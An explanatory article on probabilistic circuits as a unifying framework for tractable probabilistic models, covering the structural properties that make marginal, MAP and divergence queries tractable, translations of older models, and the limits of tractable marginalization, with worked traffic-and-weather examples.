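# Guy Van den Broeck and probabilistic circuits as a framework for tractable probabilistic models

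## What problem were probabilistic circuits meant to solve?

A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution as a graph of simple distributions, multiplications and weighted additions. Given values for the variables, it computes their probability. If the graph obeys certain structural rules, a computer can also answer much harder questions about the distribution exactly and quickly. In *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020), Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck proposed the format as a common framework for a family of older models that researchers had developed separately and under different names.

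Guy Van den Broeck is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Statistical and Relational Artificial Intelligence (StarAI) lab. YooJung Choi and Antonio Vergari were also at UCLA when the three wrote the manuscript.

### Questions about traffic

Choi and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a Los Angeles commuter whose navigation software contains a probabilistic model. The model has a variable for the weather, one for the time of day, and a yes/no variable for each street that records whether it has a traffic jam. A joint distribution over these variables assigns a probability (or a density, because time is continuous) to every combination of weather, time and jams.

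A query is a question about that distribution, and some queries take much more work to answer than others. "How likely is it that at noon on a sunny day only Westwood Boulevard is jammed?" fixes every variable, so the answer is the value of the distribution at a single point. "How likely is it that it rains and Westwood is jammed?" fixes only two variables, which makes it a marginal query. Answering it naively means integrating over the time of day and summing over every combination of jams on the other streets. With fifty streets in the model, that is 2⁴⁹ combinations, about 563 trillion. Conditional queries ("given that it is noon, how likely is a jam?") take about as much work, since each is a ratio of two marginals. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) query asks for the most likely complete state that agrees with what the commuter already knows, such as the most likely pattern of jams at nine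 on a rainy morning. A commuter would really want to know at what time of day a jam somewhere on the route is most likely, which combines a maximum, a sum over irrelevant variables, and an "or" over the streets of the route.

Choi and colleagues call a class of queries tractable on a family of models if one can answer every query in the class exactly, on every model in the family, in time polynomial in the size of the model. So a model is tractable only relative to a class of queries, and the same family can be tractable for one class but not for another.

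This definition bounds query time in terms of the size of the model, which need not track the number of variables. A model can therefore satisfy the definition and still be too large to be useful. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2020), a set of tutorial slides from the same year, adds the missing condition that query time is polynomial in the number of variables only if the model's size is also polynomial in that number.

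### Easy to write down, hard to query

Some classes of query on a Bayesian network can take far more computation than others. A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable, arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, and a table of conditional probabilities at each node. The probability of a complete state is the product of one table entry per variable, so computing it takes time linear in the number of variables.

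Marginal queries on the same networks are #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as counting how many true/false assignments make a logical formula true, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. MAP queries are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions one can check quickly. A polynomial-time method for MAP queries would therefore yield one for all of those problems. Vergari and colleagues point out that even approximating a marginal to within a very large relative error is NP-hard in general.

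These are worst-case results about Bayesian networks as a family, and inference is easier in some networks. The difficulty depends on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. With *n* yes/no variables and treewidth *w*, computing exact marginals takes time proportional to *n* · 2ʷ, and Vergari and colleagues put the practical limit at a treewidth of around 20. One can therefore keep inference fast by using only tree-like networks from the start, but networks with a fixed treewidth can't represent every distribution.

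The neural generative models of the 2010s, by contrast, could answer few probability queries exactly. A generative adversarial network produces convincing samples but defines no explicit probability for them, so it cannot give even the probability of a complete state. A variational autoencoder defines a density, but it cannot be computed exactly. Normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps, give the exact probability of a complete state but generally not marginals. Autoregressive models, which include GPT-style language models, predict each variable from the ones before it. They also give the probability of a complete state, but only those marginals that suit the chosen variable order.

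Choi and colleagues find it ironic that the closer models came to fitting the true distribution, the less probabilistic reasoning people could do with them, since such reasoning was supposedly the reason for having a distribution. Their complaint is fair for anyone who needs arbitrary marginals. It has less force for people who only want samples, who account for a lot of the demand for generative models.

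### The models that came first

All of this was already known in 2020, and tractable models existed long before the complaint. *Recent Advancements in Tractable Probabilistic Inference* (Jaini, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) traces them to graphical models, automated reasoning in logic, and statistics, fields that shared little vocabulary.

The hidden Markov model dates from the 1960s; Choi and colleagues credit Stratonovich, and Baum and Petrie. It describes a sequence using an unobserved state that can change at each step and emits one observed symbol per step. The probability of an observed sequence is a sum over every path the hidden state could have taken, and with ten states and a hundred steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths. Instead of listing them, an algorithm can keep ten running totals, one for each state the model might currently be in. Updating these takes about a hundred multiplications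 per step, or ten thousand for the whole sequence. Ordering the sums and products this way allows intermediate results to be reused. The same decade produced the Kalman filter, which tracks a continuous hidden state, and Chow and Liu's algorithm for learning tree-shaped distributions from data.

Probabilistic circuits also grew out of logic. A logical circuit represents a true/false formula as a graph of AND and OR gates. In knowledge compilation, researchers translate a formula into a circuit whose structure lets them answer each question about the formula with a quick pass through the gates, though the translation itself may take a long time. If the structure is right, they can replace AND with multiplication and OR with addition, and put weights on the inputs. The circuit then adds up the weights of all the assignments that make the formula true. This operation, called weighted model counting,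 is enough to compute probabilities in a Bayesian network once the network is encoded as a weighted formula.

Adnan Darwiche, also at UCLA, did much of the founding work. His arithmetic circuits of 2003 turn a Bayesian network into a graph of additions and multiplications. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, considers them probably the earliest examples of probabilistic circuits. Darwiche (2022) recalls in a later survey, *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, that researchers first proposed such circuits as "compiled objects", meaning faster forms of a model or formula that somebody already had.

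Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos presented sum-product networks in 2011 as a new deep architecture for machine learning. One showpiece was image completion, in which a single trained model can fill in whichever patch of a face is missing, without retraining. Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which Kisa and colleagues introduced in 2014, again came from the logical side. They are meant for distributions that must obey logical rules, so any state that breaks the rules gets probability zero. Related formalisms included probabilistic decision graphs (Jaeger, 2004), AND/OR search spaces (Marinescu and Dechter, 2005) and cutset networks (Rahman and colleagues, 2014).

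Each line of work brought its own notation. Some researchers drew their graphs from parents down to children, others from inputs up to outputs. Writers on sum-product networks used "completeness" for the property that the circuit literature calls smoothness, and researchers on Bayesian networks called a MAP query a "most probable explanation". Van den Broeck and co-workers came to call this an "alphabet soup". The framework therefore had to address both the old conflict between rich models and exact answers and a scattered literature, which made it hard to see that several groups had found similar ways around that conflict.

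Peharz, who helped teach the framework from early on, writes that probabilistic circuits are an attempt to bring existing lines of research under one syntax, not a novel class of model.

### What a circuit is

Formally, a probabilistic circuit is a directed acyclic graph, that is, a graph of one-way connections with no loops, together with its numerical parameters. It has three kinds of unit:

- An input unit holds a simple distribution over one or a few variables, for instance a coin flip or a bell curve, and outputs the probability or density of the value it receives.
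- A product unit multiplies the outputs of the units that feed it: *C*(x) = ∏ᵢ *C*ᵢ(x).
- A sum unit adds them up with non-negative weights: *C*(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ *C*ᵢ(x).

The scope of a unit is the set of variables it depends on. An input unit's scope is the set of variables in its distribution, and any other unit's scope is the union of the scopes of its inputs. The final unit's scope contains all the variables. The size of a circuit is its number of edges.

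Sum units let a circuit express correlations, as in a toy circuit over two yes/no variables, rain and a traffic jam on Westwood. In this example, 30 percent of days are stormy, with a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.8 chance of a jam. On the remaining days, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. Four input units hold these four distributions, two product units combine them into one joint distribution per kind of day, and a sum unit with weights 0.3 and 0.7 mixes the two. For the state "rain and jam", the product units output 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the sum unit outputs 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.23. Rain and jams are independent within each kind of day but correlated in the mixture. Overall, rain has probability 0.34 and a jam 0.38, so if the two were independent, they would coincide with a probability of only about 0.13, rather than 0.23.

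Larger circuits work the same way. One evaluates the units in order, starting with the inputs, and stores each result for later units to reuse, so a pass takes time proportional to the number of edges. Stacking and sharing units also saves much space. Choi and colleagues show a circuit over four variables that would unfold into a flat mixture of 32 components, and in general the number of components can grow exponentially with the number of variables. One pass through any circuit gives the value it encodes for a complete state. For marginals, MAP and the other queries, the circuit must also meet conditions on scopes and on which inputs can be nonzero together.

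In a graphical model such as a Bayesian network, the nodes are variables and the edges describe dependence. Computing an answer requires a separate algorithm, and the amount of computation varies from network to network. A circuit is a different kind of graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges fix the order in which to carry them out. The graph is itself the algorithm, so its size determines the amount of computation.

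A probabilistic circuit is an unusual kind of neural network. Its sum units compute weighted sums, as ordinary artificial neurons do before their nonlinear step, and its nonlinearity comes from the input distributions and the multiplications. Peharz gives the example of a classifier trained to predict a label from some features, which has learned one conditional distribution and can't be used to predict half of the features from the other half. A circuit represents the joint distribution, from which all such predictions follow. But it has to satisfy structural constraints that other networks can ignore, and its sparse connections are harder to run efficiently on graphics processors.

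### Taught first, written up later

Researchers could learn about the framework from lectures before there was a manuscript to cite. In July 2019, Van den Broeck, Nicola Di Mauro and Vergari gave a two-hour tutorial on tractable probabilistic models at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Their abstract in UAI's *Tutorials* (2019) already includes the "alphabet soup" of models and the plan to represent them all as probabilistic circuits.

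By February 2020 the tutorial's title included circuits. The speakers, now Vergari, Choi, Robert Peharz and Van den Broeck, taught it at the AAAI conference in New York in four parts: why tractable inference matters, what circuits are, how to learn them from data, and how they relate to other formalisms. The half-day version for that year's IJCAI conference, *Probabilistic Circuits*, kept the same four parts, with 40 minutes each for the first and last and an hour each for the middle two. The four New York speakers also gave the tutorial at the European conference, ECAI (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2020).

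Three years later, Van den Broeck and Choi (2023) presented *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits* to database theorists and logicians at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The opening slides now included GPT among the model acronyms, and the talk presented circuits more broadly as "an assembly language for tractable logic and probabilistic reasoning". One of the eight questions around which they organised the session was whether all tractable distributions are probabilistic circuits.

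The October 2020 manuscript was supposed to answer that question too, in a part that never came out. Choi's website still listed it in April 2025 as unpublished and "an incomplete work in progress", and no later version seems to have appeared. The table of contents lists thirteen sections, but the text stops after the ninth, where Choi and colleagues promise the rest in instalments in a footnote. The missing sections cover transformations of circuits, the translation of the older models into circuits, the link to logic, and the conclusions. Vergari, Choi and colleagues took up the transformations in a 2021 conference paper, *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*. The missing translations are a more awkward gap, because the manuscript is presented as a unifying framework and they would have shown how the older models fit into it.

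## Which structural properties make which queries tractable?

A simpler variant of the rain-and-jam circuit is enough to show most of the properties at work:

*p* = 0.3 · [rain] · Bernoulli(jam; 0.8) + 0.7 · [dry] · Bernoulli(jam; 0.1)

The input unit [rain] outputs 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and Bernoulli(jam; 0.8) is a coin flip that comes up "jam" with probability 0.8. The four complete states have probabilities 0.24 (rain, jam), 0.06 (rain, no jam), 0.07 (dry, jam) and 0.63 (dry, no jam).

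The marginal p(jam) is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, and the circuit can compute it without listing the states. Each input unit over an unobserved variable outputs its total over all values of that variable, which is 1 for both [rain] and [dry]. The product units then output 0.8 and 0.1, and the sum unit outputs 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Another pass with rain also fixed gives 0.24, so p(rain | jam) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

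To find the MAP state, one replaces the sum unit with a maximum and has each unobserved input output its largest value. The branches then evaluate to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Tracing the larger branch back to its inputs gives the MAP state, which is dry with no jam.

With four states, these passes save no work. In a city-sized model they would replace the enormous sums, so it is important to know when they give the right answer.

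### Marginals

The marginal pass relies on two facts of arithmetic. The total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the totals. And if *f* and *g* share no variables, the total of their product is the product of their totals:

Σ *f*(x) *g*(y) = (Σ *f*(x)) · (Σ *g*(y))

Applying these two rules from the output unit down reduces a huge sum or integral to smaller ones, each involving a single simple distribution at an input unit. The product rule requires decomposability, meaning that the inputs of each product unit share no variables. The sum rule requires smoothness, meaning that all inputs of each sum unit have the same scope.

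Suppose a product unit multiplies two fair-coin distributions over the same variable, which violates decomposability. Its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails, and the correct total is the sum of these products, 0.5. But the pass totals each input separately and then multiplies the totals, so it returns 1 × 1 = 1.

The circuit 0.5 · [X₁=1] + 0.5 · [X₂=1] over two binary variables is not smooth. Its values for the four states are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2, but the pass again returns 1. The input [X₁=1] ignores X₂, so its value should be counted once for each value of X₂, but the pass counts it only once in total. Multiplying that branch by a unit over X₂ that always outputs 1, and so sums to 2, corrects this, and the other branch needs the same kind of unit over X₁. For a continuous variable with an unbounded range, this fix can make the total infinite.

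Smoothness and decomposability depend on which variable each input unit is defined over, so the shape of the graph alone doesn't determine them. Choi and colleagues draw two circuits with the same graph and parameters, but only one is smooth and decomposable, while the other is neither.

The same pass also computes the probabilities of intervals ("a jam between eight and nine") and computes moments, which are averages of products of powers of the variables. Means, variances and covariances follow from moments. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average of rain × jam in the weather circuit is 0.24, and the covariance is 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.147.

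### The most likely state

Maximization, like summation, can be done separately on each child of a decomposable product, but sum units make it difficult. For example, a sum unit might give equal weight to two distributions, one with a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, the other with b at 0.4 and c at 0.6. The mixture gives a 0.3, b 0.4 and c 0.3, so the mode is b. Replacing the sum with a maximum returns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and selects a or c, because it doesn't add the two contributions of 0.2 that make b the most probable value.

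Determinism rules this out. A circuit is deterministic if at most one input of each sum unit is nonzero for every complete state. Each sum then equals its largest term, so one can maximise over branches and over states in either order. The weather circuit is deterministic because [rain] and [dry] are never both 1. The earlier circuit with stormy and ordinary days isn't, because any weather can occur on either kind of day. In that circuit, the maximum pass finds the right state (dry, no jam) but gives it the value 0.504 instead of 0.51.

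Van den Broeck and Choi attribute the problem to hidden variables. A mixture has an unobserved variable, the component that produced the state, and a MAP query requires summing over it before maximising. Adding that variable to the circuit explicitly makes the circuit deterministic, but a MAP query on the enlarged circuit finds the most likely *pair* of state and component rather than the most likely state. In the a-b-c example the result is 0.3, the same value the faulty pass returned.

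For MAP queries, a weaker property called consistency can replace decomposability. A product unit is consistent if any variable that its inputs share occurs in only one input unit below it, so the branches share that unit. Suppose two branches share an input unit for a coin with heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.4. Their product is 0.36 for heads and 0.16 for tails, so its maximum is 0.6 × 0.6. Maximising the branches separately gives the same result because both peak at heads. If they used different input units for the coin, one might peak at heads and the other at tails. Consistency is not enough for the marginal pass, which returns 1 in this example although the correct total is 0.52.

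Researchers usually want marginals from the same circuit, so they require decomposability anyway. For example, *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland and Choi, 2025) uses smoothness, decomposability and determinism for MAP.

### Maximising some variables and summing the rest

"Which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed on a Monday?" is a marginal MAP query because it asks for the most likely state of some variables, the query variables, after summing over others, such as the time of day. The pass through the circuit turns a sum unit into a maximum if the unit's scope contains a query variable and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

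For this to work, the circuit needs marginal determinism with respect to the query variables. Once their values are fixed, each sum unit that depends on them may have at most one nonzero input, whatever values the other variables take. The weather circuit has this property for rain, so the pass correctly returns max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7 as the probability of the most likely weather. It lacks the property for jams, because both branches remain possible when the jam variable is fixed. The pass therefore returns 0.63 for "no jam", while the true probability is 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69.

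A circuit that can answer marginal and MAP queries efficiently may not be able to do the same for queries that combine the two. The weather circuit is a small naive Bayes model, in which one class variable (the weather) determines the probabilities of otherwise independent features. Naive Bayes models have small circuits that are smooth, decomposable and deterministic, yet finding the most likely features with the class summed out is NP-hard.

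The property is also awkward to use because it applies to one particular set of query variables. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) calls this infeasible for anyone who wants to ask varied marginal MAP queries, and adds that enforcing the property on an arbitrary existing circuit is intractable. Requiring the property for every set at once is too restrictive, since Choi and colleagues show that such a circuit can give every state a positive probability only if it treats all variables as independent.

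It is easier to build marginal determinism into a circuit from the start. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, first choose the sets of variables for which it should hold, then learn a circuit that respects them. They also note that determinism and marginal determinism don't imply each other. Marginal determinism is stricter at sum units that contain query variables, but it places no condition on other sum units.

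### Queries about two circuits

An expectation query computes the average of a function *f* under the distribution *p*, Σ *p*(x) *f*(x), where *f* is also a circuit. If *f* outputs 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of the event. Expectation queries can therefore handle the commuter's "or" over the streets of a route, which no marginal query can express.

The algorithm visits pairs of units, one from each circuit. For two sum units, it adds up the results for every pair of branches. For two product units, it needs to match their factors:

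Σ *p*₁(x) *p*₂(y) · *f*₁(x) *f*₂(y) = (Σ *p*₁(x) *f*₁(x)) · (Σ *p*₂(y) *f*₂(y))

This works only if both circuits split their variables in the same way. If one separates the weather from everything else while the other keeps weather and time together, their factors don't pair up. Each circuit must therefore have structured decomposability, meaning that all its products with the same scope split that scope in the same way, and both circuits must follow the same scheme. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

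For the event "rain or jam", let *f* = [rain] · 1 + [dry] · [jam], where 1 is a unit over jams that always outputs 1. Two of the four pairs of branches combine rain with dry, so they contribute 0. The other two contribute 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The total is 0.37, which equals one minus the probability of "dry, no jam".

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), measures how much a distribution *q* differs from *p*. It can compare traffic on rainy and sunny days, for example. It contains the logarithm of a sum, which breaks up into simpler logarithms only if a single term is nonzero, so both circuits must also be deterministic. Let *q* be the weather circuit with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Only matching branches contribute to the divergence, which is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.082.

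The table lists the conditions that Choi and colleagues prove sufficient for tractability, assuming the input units can answer the query for their own simple distributions.

| Query | What it asks for | Sufficient properties |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Probability of a partial state | Smooth, decomposable |
| Conditional | Probability of one partial state given another | Smooth, decomposable |
| Moment | Average of a product of powers of the variables, such as a mean | Smooth, decomposable |
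| MAP | Most likely complete state that agrees with the evidence | Consistent, deterministic |
| Marginal MAP | Most likely state of some variables, summing over others | Smooth, decomposable, marginal deterministic for those variables |
| Expectation | Average of one circuit's output under another's distribution | Smooth, structured decomposable, both circuits split alike |
| KL divergence | How much one distribution differs from another | As for expectation, and both circuits deterministic |

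### Are the properties necessary?

Choi and colleagues also prove a converse for marginals and MAP. If the single pass returns correct marginals on a circuit structure for every setting of its parameters, then the structure must be smooth and decomposable (their Theorem 19). Likewise, if the maximum pass always returns the correct MAP value, the structure must be consistent and deterministic (Theorem 33).

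The proof for marginals unrolls the circuit into one flat sum of products of input units. If the circuit isn't decomposable, some product contains two inputs that share a variable. The marginal requires the integral of their product over that variable, but the pass multiplies their separate integrals, and some choice of parameters makes the two results differ. The proof for determinism uses parameters for which two inputs of a sum unit are both nonzero at the most likely state. Computing that state's probability requires adding the two inputs, which the maximum pass doesn't do.

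These theorems precisely characterise one algorithm across all parameter settings. They aren't hardness results about the distributions, so a circuit without the properties may still be easy to query. If both coins in the faulty product always land heads, the true total is 1 and the pass is right. Even with fair coins, a program could first merge the two inputs into one unit with values 0.25 and 0.25, then sum them to get the correct 0.5. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that other polynomial-time routines may exist where the pass fails.

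Choi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for tractable marginal MAP but leave the necessary conditions open. One of their examples shows that the sufficient conditions are too strict. A sum unit mixes two distributions over X₁, each multiplied by the same smaller sum unit over X₂. When X₂ is the query variable, the top unit violates marginal determinism. But both branches share the factor for X₂, so one can factor it out and get the right answer by replacing only the smaller sum with a maximum.

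They still appear to be open. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024), in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, treat marginal MAP within a much more general theory, but give sufficient conditions and warn that these may not be necessary for particular queries. They also found that an earlier published condition, meant to cover a class of two-level queries including marginal MAP, wasn't sufficient. Their counterexample is the formula "(X and Y) or (X and not Y)". With X true, both values of Y satisfy it, so the maximum over X of the number of satisfying values of Y is 2, but the published algorithm returns 1.

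### Building queries from operations

Before 2021, each new query tended to need its own algorithm and proof, often for one kind of model at a time. An exact algorithm for KL divergence existed for probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, while one for entropy, a simpler quantity, came later and for a different model. Vergari and colleagues' *Compositional Atlas* replaces this approach with a set of operations that take circuits and return circuits: sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials. A query is a pipeline of these operations that ends in an integral. For each operation, the paper establishes which properties the input circuits need, which properties the output circuit has, and how long the operation takes. If every output meets the requirements of the next step, the query is tractable, and chaining the steps gives an algorithm for it.

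Computing expectations relies on the rule for products. If two circuits split their variables in the same way, Vergari and colleagues call them compatible. Their product is then decomposable and takes time at most proportional to |*p*| · |*q*| to compute. Powers are simple for deterministic circuits because only one branch of each sum can be nonzero for a given input. This means (Σ θᵢ *p*ᵢ)^α equals Σ θᵢ^α *p*ᵢ^α, so the power has the same graph, with the weights and inputs raised to α. Determinism also makes logarithms tractable. Exponentials are hard even for structured-decomposable circuits, because the exponential of a product is neither a product nor a sum of exponentials.

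From these rules Vergari and colleagues derive a result for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL divergence as a limiting case and for which no exact circuit algorithm existed:

D = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α)

(They print the factor as 1/(1 − α), which flips the sign but makes no difference to tractability.) The derivation runs backwards from the last step:

1. The final sum needs a smooth and decomposable circuit for the product *p*^α · *q*^(1−α).
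2. By the product rule, such a circuit exists if the two powers are compatible.
3. By the power rule, if *p* and *q* are deterministic, their powers keep their structure, so the powers are compatible whenever *p* and *q* are.

The divergence is therefore tractable for compatible, deterministic circuits, in time proportional to |*p*| · |*q*|. For the two weather circuits with α = 2, squaring *p* turns its weights into 0.09 and 0.49, and inverting *q* turns both of its weights into 2. The circuits differ only in their weights, so the sum is 0.18 + 0.98 = 1.16, and the divergence is ln 1.16 ≈ 0.148.

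Vergari and colleagues tested the pipelines on circuits learned from 20 standard datasets. Most queries took less than a second. The slowest was KL divergence on a DNA dataset, which took about 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than three million edges. An existing hand-optimised program took 220 seconds for that query but was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits.

The 2021 set of operations did not include maximisation, which Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues later added. By then, Wang and Kwiatkowska had used pipelines with intermediate marginal steps to develop the first polynomial-time algorithm on circuits for backdoor adjustment, a standard formula for estimating a causal effect, such as that of road works on traffic, from observational data. Wang and colleagues reduced the algorithm's running time from quadratic to linear in the size of the circuit, under different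 determinism conditions.

Vergari and colleagues also prove that computing the product of two circuits as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard in general, even if each circuit is deterministic and structured decomposable. The difficulty arises because the two circuits can split their variables differently. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) uses this result to show that no polynomial-time method can rearrange one circuit to match the other for all such circuits, under the standard assumption that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. Such a method could make any two of these circuits compatible, and the easy product rule for compatible circuits would then solve the hard problem.

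Some pairs of circuits are still easy to multiply. Wang and colleagues note that some incompatible circuits can be rearranged efficiently, and that one can multiply a deterministic circuit by itself in linear time even if it isn't structured decomposable.

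## Is every tractable model a circuit, and what does tractability cost?

The unreleased part of the 2020 manuscript would have translated the older models into circuits, one by one. The translation of the hidden Markov model is the easiest to follow by hand, and researchers use this model for most large language experiments with circuits.

### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

Suppose each day is either stormy or ordinary, but the only record is whether Westwood had a jam. The first day is stormy with probability 0.3. A stormy day follows another stormy day with probability 0.5, and an ordinary day with probability 0.2. A jam has probability 0.8 on stormy days and 0.2 on ordinary ones. To build a circuit for two days, one starts with the second:

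1. Make an input unit for each kind of weather on day two, holding the jam probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
2. For each kind of weather on day one, add a sum unit that mixes those two inputs, using the chances of tomorrow's weather as weights. If day two has a jam, the sums are 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 after a stormy day and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 after an ordinary one.
3. Multiply each sum by an input unit for day one. If day one also has a jam, the products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064.
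4. Mix the products with the first day's weather probabilities: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.1648.

So the probability of two jams in a row is about 16 percent. For longer sequences, one repeats steps 2 and 3. With *h* hidden states, each extra day adds about *h*² edges.

Each product separates one day from all later days, which makes the circuit structured decomposable. It is smooth because the inputs of each sum cover the same days. But it isn't deterministic, since a jam can occur in either kind of weather. One can therefore skip days with missing records without approximation and with little computation, but the maximum pass may fail to find the most likely sequence of jams. Finding the most likely *weather* for a known sequence of jams is easier because the circuit is deterministic once the weather variables are explicit.

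The other main formalisms also translate into smooth, decomposable circuits, with different additional properties:

| Model | Structured decomposable | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Yes | No |
| Bayesian network of bounded treewidth, no hidden variables | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilistic sentential decision diagram | Yes | Yes |
| Cutset network | Not in general | Yes |
| Sum-product network | Not in general | Not in general |

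A cutset network, for example, branches on the value of one variable at a time, so only one branch can fit a given state. Its branches may split the remaining variables in different ways.

### A model that didn't fit

Determinantal point processes were harder to translate into circuits. These are distributions over subsets that favour variety, so a city could use one to choose traffic sensors that don't duplicate each other. A matrix records how similar the items are, and the weight of a subset is the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two sensors with similarity 0.9, the empty set and each single sensor have weight 1, while the pair has weight 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The total is 3.19, so the process picks both sensors with probability about 0.06. With *n* items there are 2ⁿ subsets, but a single determinant gives their total weight in about *n*³ steps, and marginals are also tractable.

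Determinantal point processes compute probabilities with determinants, which involve subtraction, whereas the circuits in the 2020 manuscript have non-negative weights. Honghua Zhang, Steven Holtzen and Van den Broeck studied this mismatch in 2020. For some determinantal point processes, any decomposable circuit with only non-negative weights must be exponentially large.

Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits*, changed what the circuit computes. Their circuits represent a generating polynomial, which stores the probability of each state as a coefficient. For the four-state weather circuit with *r* for rain and *j* for a jam, it is

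*g* = 0.63 + 0.06*r* + 0.07*j* + 0.24*rj*

A variable appears in a term only if it is true in the corresponding state. Setting *r* to 1 and adding the coefficients of *j* gives p(jam) = 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31. The generating polynomial of a determinantal point process is a determinant, so a small circuit can compute it.

Zhang and colleagues described the new circuits as strictly more expressive efficient than determinantal point processes and earlier probabilistic circuits. One family is at least as expressive efficient as another if it can represent all of the other's distributions with at most a polynomial increase in size.

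The advantage over earlier circuits depends on the sign of the weights. In *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Broadrick, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2024) compared four ways of encoding a distribution over yes/no variables as a polynomial, including the generating polynomial and the encoding that ordinary probabilistic circuits use. They proved that one can convert a circuit for any one encoding into a circuit for any other with only a polynomial increase in size. Converting a generating circuit of size *s* over *n* variables produces an ordinary circuit with at most on the order of *s* · *n*² edges.

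The conversion first introduces divisions and then eliminates them with a technique that Volker Strassen published in 1973. The resulting circuit can have negative weights, so determinantal point processes fit the circuit format if negative weights are allowed. The equivalence is for yes/no variables. For variables with four or more values, Broadrick and colleagues show that marginal inference on generating circuits is #P-hard.

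### Does a fast algorithm imply a small circuit?

All the models so far have small circuits. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether every tractable model must have one, including any that nobody has thought of yet. They considered functions of yes/no variables, and arithmetic circuits that output multilinear polynomials, in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power.

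Every function of yes/no variables has exactly one such polynomial. For the weather distribution it is

*p*(*r*, *j*) = 0.63 − 0.57*r* − 0.56*j* + 0.74*rj*

With *r* = *j* = 1, the polynomial *p*(*r*, *j*) equals 0.24, the probability of rain and a jam. Setting a variable to ½ gives the average over its two values, so doubling *p*(½, 1) gives the marginal p(jam) = 0.31. A small circuit for the polynomial therefore makes marginals easy to compute.

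The converse fails for ordinary marginals, under a standard complexity assumption. The counterexample is a function that outputs 1 if its variables satisfy a system of parity equations, such as "an odd number of these three variables are true", and 0 otherwise. Each marginal counts the solutions with some variables fixed. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, computes this count quickly because each independent equation halves the number of solutions.

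Counting the solutions with exactly *k* true variables is #P-hard for this function. A small multilinear circuit would make that count easy, because one could convert the circuit so that each true variable contributes the same symbol *t*, then read off the coefficient of *t*ᵏ. In the weather example, this turns the generating polynomial into 0.63 + 0.13*t* + 0.24*t*², so the probability of exactly one of rain and jam is 0.13. The parity function therefore has tractable marginals but no efficiently constructible small circuit, unless every #P problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

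Broadrick and colleagues obtained a positive result by requiring the algorithm to handle virtual evidence as well as ordinary evidence. Ordinary evidence rules out some states completely, while virtual evidence multiplies the probabilities of states by chosen weights, which can express an unreliable observation. Suppose the commuter hears a noise that is four times as likely in rain as in dry weather. Multiplying the rainy states by 4 gives a total of 4 × 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.9, of which the states with a jam contribute 4 × 0.24 + 0.07 = 1.03. The probability of a jam rises from 0.31 to 1.03 / 1.9 ≈ 0.54, compared with 0.8 if the commuter knew it was raining.

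Computing marginals with arbitrary virtual evidence is equivalent to evaluating the multilinear polynomial at any point, not just at 0, ½ and 1. The theorem also assumes a real RAM, an idealised computer that can store any real number in one memory cell and do arithmetic on it in one step. If a polynomial-time algorithm on such a machine computes marginals with virtual evidence for a class of distributions, the multilinear polynomials of those distributions have polynomial-size circuits.

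The proof turns the algorithm into a circuit. The algorithm may compare numbers and branch, but at least one branch computes a formula that equals the polynomial everywhere. Removing the comparisons from that branch leaves a sequence of arithmetic operations, which is a circuit.

Van den Broeck (2025) introduced this result in *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, by joking that the audience had been promised reasoning algorithms and got "another lousy feedforward neural network". The conditions "real RAM" and "virtual evidence" both matter, although they appear in parentheses on his slide. The parity function is the obstacle to a version for ordinary marginals, and whether the corresponding statement holds for standard computers, which work with finite strings of digits, is still open.

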